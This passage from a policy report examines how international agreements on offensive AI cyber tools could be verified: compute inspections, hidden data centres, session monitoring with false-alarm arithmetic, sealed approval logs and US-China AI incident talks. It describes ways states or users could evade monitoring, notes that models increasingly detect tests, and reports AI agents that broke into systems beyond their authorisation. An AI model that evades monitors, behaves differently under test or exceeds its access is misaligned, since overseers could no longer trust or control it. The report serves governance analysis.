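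Afterwards, the inspectors choose parts of the run at random. The developer brings the matching records to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and continue to guard. A computer there repeats those parts of the training and checks whether they give the declared result. Only the verdict leaves the building, so the inspectors never get a copy of the model. They can also use power meters to estimate how much computing the original data centre did and look for computing that the records don't account for.

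Most of this is still research. Some leading chips already have the security features, known as confidential computing, but Harack and colleagues aren't certain that anyone can build a neutral data centre secure enough for the job. Repeating a training run exactly is also difficult, because small hardware differences change the result slightly. Inspectors would have to tolerate some mismatch without letting a developer hide a violation in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster when neither side trusts the other's processors.

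Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until this research has advanced a lot. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. That is fast for arms control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the nuclear non-proliferation regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more physical access can often make up for missing technology, so inspectors may not have to wait for every device.

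### Looking for what a state leaves out

None of these records would help if the developer trained the model in a building inspectors didn't know about. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ways to look for such a building without the state's cooperation. Satellites can detect the heat from a large data centre, and electricity records can show unusual demand. Customs and financial records may show who has been buying AI chips.

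A determined state could try to hide a data centre by building it underground and pumping its heat into a lake, or by placing it next to a power station, where heavy electricity use looks normal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could hide one under the sea, and whether thermal, acoustic or visual surveillance would find it. It is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train a leading model.

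People who know about a secret project may be a better source than satellites. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from other fields. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, and an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's nuclear programme in 2002. These cases also show that a programme can stay hidden for a long time when nobody talks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the most promising ways to find covert AI projects. Inspectors could also interview researchers, and any inconsistent answers might help them decide where to look next.

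The precedents and evasion methods in the table come mainly from Scher and from Wasil, Reed and colleagues.

| Method | Precedent | Readiness for AI | How a state could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Chemical Weapons Convention | Usable now | Leave out a site |
| Satellite images and power records | Nuclear inspectors' use of satellite images | Usable for large sites | Build underground; spread chips over small sites |
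| Chip accounting | Tracking of nuclear material | Customs checks exist; tracking built into chips needs more work | Use older or locally made chips |
| On-site inspection | 18 inspections a year for each side under the New START nuclear treaty | Usable if the host agrees | Hide hardware; alter logs |
| Records of computing work and re-running of samples | Graphics cards that detect cryptocurrency mining | Mostly research | Alter the chip's software; design records to pass a partial re-run |
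| Interviews and whistleblowers | US rewards for reporting financial fraud | Usable now | Use a small, loyal team |
| Intelligence gathering | Most arms-control treaties | In use | Keep the project small and isolated |

Most of the verification methods that already work depend on people or large physical objects, and a cyber-specialised fine-tune may involve very few of either.

### Why small projects escape

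Baker and colleagues deal only with projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They chose this scope partly to keep verification from intruding on smaller projects. Fine-tuning a model for cyber tasks is usually a much smaller project, so their system wouldn't cover most cyber fine-tuning even if it worked perfectly.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

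The million-dollar fine-tune that OpenAI imagined would need approval under this draft. But the larger *Cyber-Zero* run used at most 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about 80 times less than the lower threshold. Somebody with the largest unmonitored cluster could repeat it in an afternoon:

(1.2 × 10²⁰) ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second) ≈ 19,000 seconds, or about five hours

The limits would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. To remain as strict, a treaty would have to reduce the 16-processor limit to about five after one year and to less than one after three. It would then cover a single H100, and soon gaming graphics cards. The MIRI draft is meant to avoid this by also restricting research on better algorithms.

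That research is hard to monitor for the same reason. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, which found that about half needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. He calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all. Even so, he expects that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most people and companies obey the law. He says this is a guess, but a rule can have an effect without reliable inspection. A ban on cyber fine-tunes might similarly deter companies but not criminals or intelligence agencies.

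Harack and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is "nearly impossible to fully govern" once a model's weights have spread widely. They consider two ways to prevent this. Developers could keep every copy of a model in a few secure places, which would rule out open-weight release. Or they could build models that cost as much to fine-tune as to train from scratch, although even the filtered biology models were cheap to retrain. Such high costs would frustrate attackers, but they would also stop users from repairing a safety problem and evaluators from using fine-tuning to find out what the model can really do.

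Scaffolds are harder still, because there may be no training run to observe. Commitments don't help find copies either, because they only show whether two files are identical, and changing one character in a copied scaffold produces a different string. An inspector would have to read the code, or have an AI system compare the code's behavior with that of known attack tools. Scher suggests automated reviews of this kind for declared AI companies, with the reviewing system reporting only possible violations. The inspector would first need access to the code, which a criminal won't provide.

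### What each restriction leaves visible

The table applies these methods to the four restrictions, with a separate row for human control of state operations.

| Restriction | What an outsider could observe | Who could observe it | How to hide it | What inspection could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-specialised fine-tunes | Published models, sales, and jobs on hosted fine-tuning services | Regulators, hosting platforms, cloud providers | Train privately on a few chips | Model weights, private training data |
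| Offensive scaffolds | Sales, public code, and traces left in attacks | Export officials, researchers, victims | Keep the code private; sell an ordinary agent and attack tools separately | Source code, unpublished exploits, clients' names |
| Exploit data and training environments | Large training runs, and the tasks and rewards in their records | Inspectors at AI companies | Mix break-ins with coding exercises; train at an undeclared site | Training methods, unpatched flaws, plans of real networks |
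| Deployment by companies | Whether a provider checks customers and monitors sessions | Auditors, cloud providers | Run an open-weight model on private hardware; split an attack into harmless-looking jobs | Customers' code and conversations |
| Human approval in state operations | Sealed approval records, if the state keeps them | National oversight bodies, perhaps a neutral institution | Leave an operation out; invent an approval | Targets, exploits, access to foreign networks |

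Company deployments, commercial sales and large training runs leave the most evidence for outsiders to check. Each involves an identifiable organisation that usually has something to lose.

### Sales and large training runs

Governments already check where some sensitive exports end up. Wasil, Reed and colleagues describe the US Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check arms deals before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses similar checks for AI chips. An auditor on a live video call might direct somebody through the customer's data centre to find the chips.

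Officials could check the buyers of an exploit-writing scaffold in a similar way, using the seller's contracts and payment records. But software is harder to track than hardware, because a customer could copy the scaffold a minute after the call ends, whereas a chip that is in the data centre during the call can't also be in another country. A seller that ran the scaffold on its own servers would have better evidence of its use, because the customer would never hold a copy.

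For training, inspectors would be most interested in how a model earned its rewards. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 reinforcement learning tasks, but 1,000 of them secretly reward break-ins. If inspectors re-run 500 tasks chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the hidden tasks is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Sampling could also catch honest mistakes, such as the hacking tasks that Moonshot found in its own training environments. But if the developer hid only 33 tasks, the chance of detection would fall to about 15%, so sampling is better at finding a large programme of offensive training than at finding a few exercises. Wei and colleagues improved a small model with 33 recordings, although so few would probably add little to a leading one.

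Inspectors could find a hidden task without recognising it as offensive. A task that rewards a model for crashing a program might be preparation for repairing the flaw, so the treaty would have to define which rewards count as offensive. The developer could also leave the tasks out of the declared records. Inspectors would then need the power readings or an employee's report to detect the undeclared work.

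The timing of inspections also matters. Inspectors who examine the plan before training starts can stop a forbidden run, but they have only the developer's description to go on. After training, they have much better records, but the developer already has the model. Harack and colleagues suggest that states might accept late checks at first and move them earlier as trust grows. Even a late check could be worthwhile for a model that writes exploits, if it came before release.

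Harack and colleagues also mention rules against training on data that could help create cyberweapons. They warn that a model may develop dangerous abilities from harmless data, as seems to have happened with Claude Opus 5's skill at finding flaws. Inspectors could confirm that a developer had followed such a rule exactly and still know little about how well the model can hack. They could test the finished model, but Scher notes that a test result can only show the need for further investigation. Models can increasingly detect tests, and researchers can't yet predict which abilities a given training run should produce.

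### Ten million coding sessions

A deployed model is harder to monitor than a training run. A user may need only one session to write a working exploit, so inspectors may have to examine a large share of all sessions. Wasil, Reed and colleagues leave the detection of forbidden deployment to future research.

Suppose a provider handles 10 million coding sessions, of which 100 are part of an attack. It has a monitor that catches 90% of the offensive sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

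true alerts = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

Only about one alert in 1,100 would be real. At five minutes each, reviewing all the alerts would take one person about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Ten attacks would trigger no alert. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one innocent session in 111,000.

A second monitor could recheck the flagged sessions. If it was as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave 81 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, which a small team could review in a couple of weeks. But the two monitors' mistakes would probably be related. A legitimate penetration test looks like an attack, so both might flag it.

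It might also fool the human reviewer because, as Harack and colleagues point out, an authorised tester and a criminal can have exactly the same exchange with a model. In a treaty system, the reviewer might work for a foreign government and would be reading private code from about 100,000 innocent sessions.

Foreign inspectors could more sensibly check whether the provider runs the monitor it promised to run. The provider would make commitments to all its session records before it knew which ones the inspectors would choose. A neutral data centre could then confirm that the approved model had produced the recorded answers and that the monitor had examined them. If the provider had skipped the monitor in one session in 100, a random sample of 500 would almost certainly include one of those sessions. The same sample would have only a 0.5% chance of including any of the 100 attacks. Sampling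 can therefore show that the provider follows its procedure, but it is almost useless for finding rare attacks.

Companies already log and filter sessions, so much of what verification would need is in place. Scher thinks they could fairly easily add a new category of forbidden use to their filters. Proving to outsiders that the filters cover every session would be much harder, since the provider might be running another copy of the model elsewhere. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly every relevant cluster to be confident. The MIRI draft mostly avoids this problem by trying to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. It is too late to do that for hacking, because capable open-weight models are already public, and Scher and colleagues accept that controlling the use of existing models would require more invasive measures.

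### Proving that a person approved an operation

A state that keeps its hacking agents under human control may want a rival to know it, if only to show that a stray attack was an accident. But in the earlier example of a military unit erasing two servers, sharing a log of the six approvals would also reveal which networks the unit had entered and how. The rival could then patch the flaws and shut the unit out.

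Approval logs are even harder to share than training records. A developer can let a neutral computer examine its model without losing the model's commercial value, but a hacking operation may depend entirely on the target not knowing about it, sometimes for years after the break-in.

Sealed records could delay the disclosure. Harack and colleagues discuss a 2013 proposal by Gubrud and Altmann for autonomous weapons. A state would keep a secret record of how it used each weapon, but immediately give other states a cryptographic commitment to that record. The state could reveal the record later, for example after a war.

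For a cyber operation, the calculation might be:

commitment = hash(approval record + secret random number)

A hash is a function that turns data into a short string and is practically impossible to reverse. Without the random number, a rival could guess likely approvals, calculate the string for each one and look for a match. The unit could combine each day's approvals into a single commitment and send it even on days when nothing had happened, so that nobody could count its operations. To prove an approval, it would reveal the record and the random number, and anyone could repeat the calculation.

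If the strings matched, the rival would know that the record existed on the day of the commitment and that nobody had changed it since, but not whether it was true. An officer might have approved a whole list without reading it, or a program might have filled in the officer's name. The state could also have run another operation without recording it.

Inspectors can check records of physical weapons against what they observe, such as the number of drones at a base. Harack and colleagues also consider checking the software in a drone's wreckage, though the hardware for this is speculative. But a hacking agent can delete itself, and its victim often can't tell who sent it, so there may be no evidence that an operation is missing from the log.

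The state would also control which records it opened, so it could publish the approvals that made it look careful and refuse to open the rest. A treaty might require it to open a record whenever another state reported an attack, but rivals could then make accusations just to learn about its operations. Even a truthful denial would be hard to prove, because the state would have to show that nothing in its whole log concerned the victim.

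A neutral data centre could help with this in principle. The state would submit its sealed log, and a program would check something narrow, such as whether every destructive action had an earlier approval. This is much simpler than having a program decide whether an attack was lawful, which Harack and colleagues expect to be extremely challenging. But the program could check only the operations in the log. A military would also have to trust that nobody could steal the log from a building it shared with its rival, and one theft could expose years of operations. Harack and colleagues doubt that states would accept even much less sensitive disclosures about their weapons.

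Sealed records would probably be more useful inside a country. A parliamentary committee or an inspector general with the right clearance could demand the full log, question the officers, and compare the approvals with the unit's computer records and budget. The commitments would stop the unit from secretly rewriting its log before the inspection. Close allies that run operations together might do something similar.

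Between rivals, the log may be most useful after an accident. If the agent wiped a hospital's records as well as the two servers, and the state opened that day's log, the hospital's government could confirm that an order naming only the two servers had existed before the attack. But it would still have to decide whether that was the order the agent received.

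## The diplomatic record: what states have accepted

A government that wants to show a stray attack was an accident must first reach the victim's government, and the two need some shared idea of what counts as an incident. States have agreed on parts of this for cyber operations in general. In September 2026, the US and China also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### The UN's cyber norms

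In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the US, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly called on all its members to follow them, and in 2021 a working group open to every member reaffirmed them by consensus. The norms are voluntary. Six of them matter most for AI agents. A state should:

- not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts;
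- not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law;
- help a country that asks for it when its critical infrastructure is under attack;
- try to stop malicious tools and techniques from spreading;
- encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly;
- not attack another country's emergency response teams.

Of these norms, the one on malicious tools comes closest to restricting scaffolds or fine-tunes. But it doesn't list the tools it covers, so each government decides what is malicious. The norm on reporting vulnerabilities weighs against a strict ban on exploit data, because good reports often include such data.

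The words "knowingly" and "intentionally" leave a gap for autonomous agents. If the military agent in the earlier example crashed the clinic's records by mistake, its government could say it had followed the norm on critical infrastructure, though it would probably still be responsible under international law.

UN members discussed these matters in a series of temporary groups from 2004. In July 2025 they agreed to replace the groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. One of its two working groups deals with specific security problems and the other with capacity-building, or helping countries that lack the staff or money to defend themselves. Since 2024, governments have also had a directory for finding the right official in another country during an incident. States can therefore discuss AI agents without starting new talks, but the mechanism works by consensus and has no inspectors.

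*From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a September study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), examines what this experience offers future talks on military AI. It highlights areas of convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence-building.

The norms should apply to AI fairly easily in one respect, because they describe conduct and its effects, not technology. Deliberately wrecking a power station's computers is the same breach whether a person or an AI agent typed the commands. The timetable is less encouraging, since states took 11 years from the first expert group to agree on a voluntary text.

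Rival states have also made narrower promises. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The security company FireEye reported the next year that Chinese intrusions had fallen, but the decline had begun more than a year before the pledge. American officials later accused China of breaking the pledge. The agreement ruled out one purpose of hacking but did not limit the tools either country could build.

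### What the US and China agreed in September

The first official US-China talks on AI risks, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The Trump administration showed little interest in reviving the talks until spring 2026, when Mythos Preview alarmed both governments.

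In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue and a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted that month's talks as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations. Trump and Xi then approved further talks and a channel for AI incidents during Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements.

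| | American announcement | Chinese announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two names probably matter little, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. The two sides differ more in what else they reported. War on the Rocks (2026) quotes a Chinese account of the presidents' meeting that also mentions jointly preventing the misuse of AI and keeping it under human control.

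### What happened in November

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements left out who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert.

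United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that both sides had confirmed the next exchange for the 27th. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the exchange took place, and no result has been confirmed.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent says they agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he also described the agreement as covering "major" military operations, which is a much narrower promise.

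No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency as saying only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack.

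A hacking agent that erases two servers may not be carrying out a major military operation. If it is, a single human approval at the start might satisfy the promise to keep humans in charge, however far the agent then spread. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### Why analysts call it confidence-building

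Arms control limits what states may have or do, usually with some way of checking compliance. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other, so that they are less likely to start a conflict by accident. War on the Rocks classifies the US–China arrangement as a confidence-building measure because it restrains neither country's AI development and has no enforcement or verification.

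The crisis channels that began in the Cold War are a somewhat encouraging precedent. The US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to create centres for exchanging notices about nuclear risks, and in 2013 the US and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises. Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. Much of the interference had already happened by then, so the warning could at best prevent more.

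Such measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. War on the Rocks warns that the negotiations can become an end in themselves, but argues that a departure from agreed behaviour may still give early warning of trouble.

The incident channel needs a threshold, and the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold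 if it crossed the border, but it might not meet Chan's.

The broader threshold wouldn't necessarily produce too many notices to handle. Mitiga's co-founder counted the agent actions that reached an outsider between July and October. Even if all of them had crossed between the US and China, the channel would have carried only about four notices a month.

Speed is a bigger problem, because a government can't warn a rival about an accident that its own companies haven't noticed or reported. Triolo says both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. OpenAI did not publicly identify its agents until five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

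### Four forms an agreement could take

The US and China have publicly agreed to only one of the four forms in the table, incident notification. The last two columns are inferences from each group's interests, not stated government positions.

| Form | Restrictions it could carry | Nearest existing commitment | Who would probably gain | Who would probably lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching export lists | Foreign sales of attack scaffolds, fine-tunes and training environments | Wassenaar; China's draft catalogue | States with their own tools | Foreign defenders who depend on imports; sellers |
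| Code of conduct for suppliers | Customer checks, scaffold sales, training data for open releases | Pall Mall Process | Large suppliers that can afford the checks | Small security firms and open-source projects |
| Incident notification | Deployment, mainly stray agents and failed tests | US–China channel; UN contact directory | Victims, and states worried about escalation | Companies with embarrassing failures |
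| Binding treaty with inspection | Large offensive training runs, training environments and company deployment | None for state cyber operations | Countries without leading developers, if it limits those that have them | Leading developers and military cyber units |

#### Matching export lists

American rules and the Chinese draft both cover tools for generating attacks, although the Chinese draft is stricter. This overlap gives the two governments some of what they would need to agree on a common core of tools that always require permission. Each would enforce its own list without having to show the other its code or its customers.

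Politics is the main obstacle to a shared list of hacking tools, because the US and China use export controls against each other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

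*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes the Treasury secretary as saying that any AI-based attack one sees comes from Chinese models. The public cases contradict this, since GTG-1002 used Claude and OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. An official who blames only Chinese models will presumably prefer controls on China to controls that both countries adopt.

#### A code of conduct for suppliers

A code could cover domestic customers and free releases, which export lists do not. It might ask companies to check who uses their strongest cyber functions and to leave material on exploit writing out of the training data for open-weight models. Moonshot and Tencent have already tried leaving out such material, so China's government could support that measure without imposing something new on its whole industry.

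The planned exchange on testing before release would be a natural place to start. Abiri argues that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before releasing a system. But the Pall Mall Process lacks Chinese and Russian support, and a voluntary code for companies wouldn't bind a military that builds its own agents.

#### Incident notification

Notification requires states to give up the least secrecy, which probably explains why they accepted it first. A government reports an accident after it happens and keeps its tools, training data and operations secret. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks with AI. Notification suits accidents much better, because a government has no reason to announce an espionage campaign like Vapor Panda's. The victim of such a campaign could use the notification channel to complain, but the accused government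 could deny responsibility.

A US–China notification channel would also leave out every other country. It would not help Australia, which has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Governments could use the UN's contact directory to send similar warnings between many more countries if they agreed on a threshold and required their companies to report.

#### A binding treaty with inspection

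Only a treaty of this kind could let foreign inspectors examine training records to verify compliance with a limit on offensive training. The binding law that states have accepted on hacking tools is aimed at criminals. The Budapest Convention of 2001 generally requires its members to outlaw making or selling programs designed mainly for computer crime, if the person intends them for that use, and it exempts authorised testing. It relies on police and courts rather than inspectors. The US has joined, but China and Russia haven't.

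Russia has proposed a binding UN convention on information security that would also cover states, and the US and its allies have opposed it. VOA reports that Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but Frudd quotes him as wanting "moderate regulations for safety purposes" with Xi. These statements leave room for a deal between the two leaders, but little room for international inspectors in American laboratories.

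According to War on the Rocks, the great powers have little interest in new arms control after the New START nuclear treaty expired in February 2026. It adds that AI makes cheating hard to detect, states don't want to disclose their capabilities, and uncertainty about future military advantages makes them reluctant to accept limits. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA.

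### What other countries have asked for

Countries outside the leading powers want different things. Brazil, Austria and others pressed for rules on autonomous weapons. On AI more broadly, many developing countries have put access and development first. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, worked on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. She told the podcast host Goldberg that some of these countries asked whether "safety" was a way to prevent access, and feared an arrangement like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. She now sees more agreement that states should discuss safety and risk.

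That suspicion would probably be strongest towards a treaty that restricted open-weight models or security fine-tunes. A free model may be the best defensive tool available to a hospital in a poorer country. That country's government would have little reason to support a treaty that took the model away but left the leading powers' military agents unrestricted. Funding for repairs, training for local defenders, or guaranteed access to defensive models could make such a treaty easier to accept. The UN mechanism's working group on capacity-building is an obvious place to negotiate these terms.
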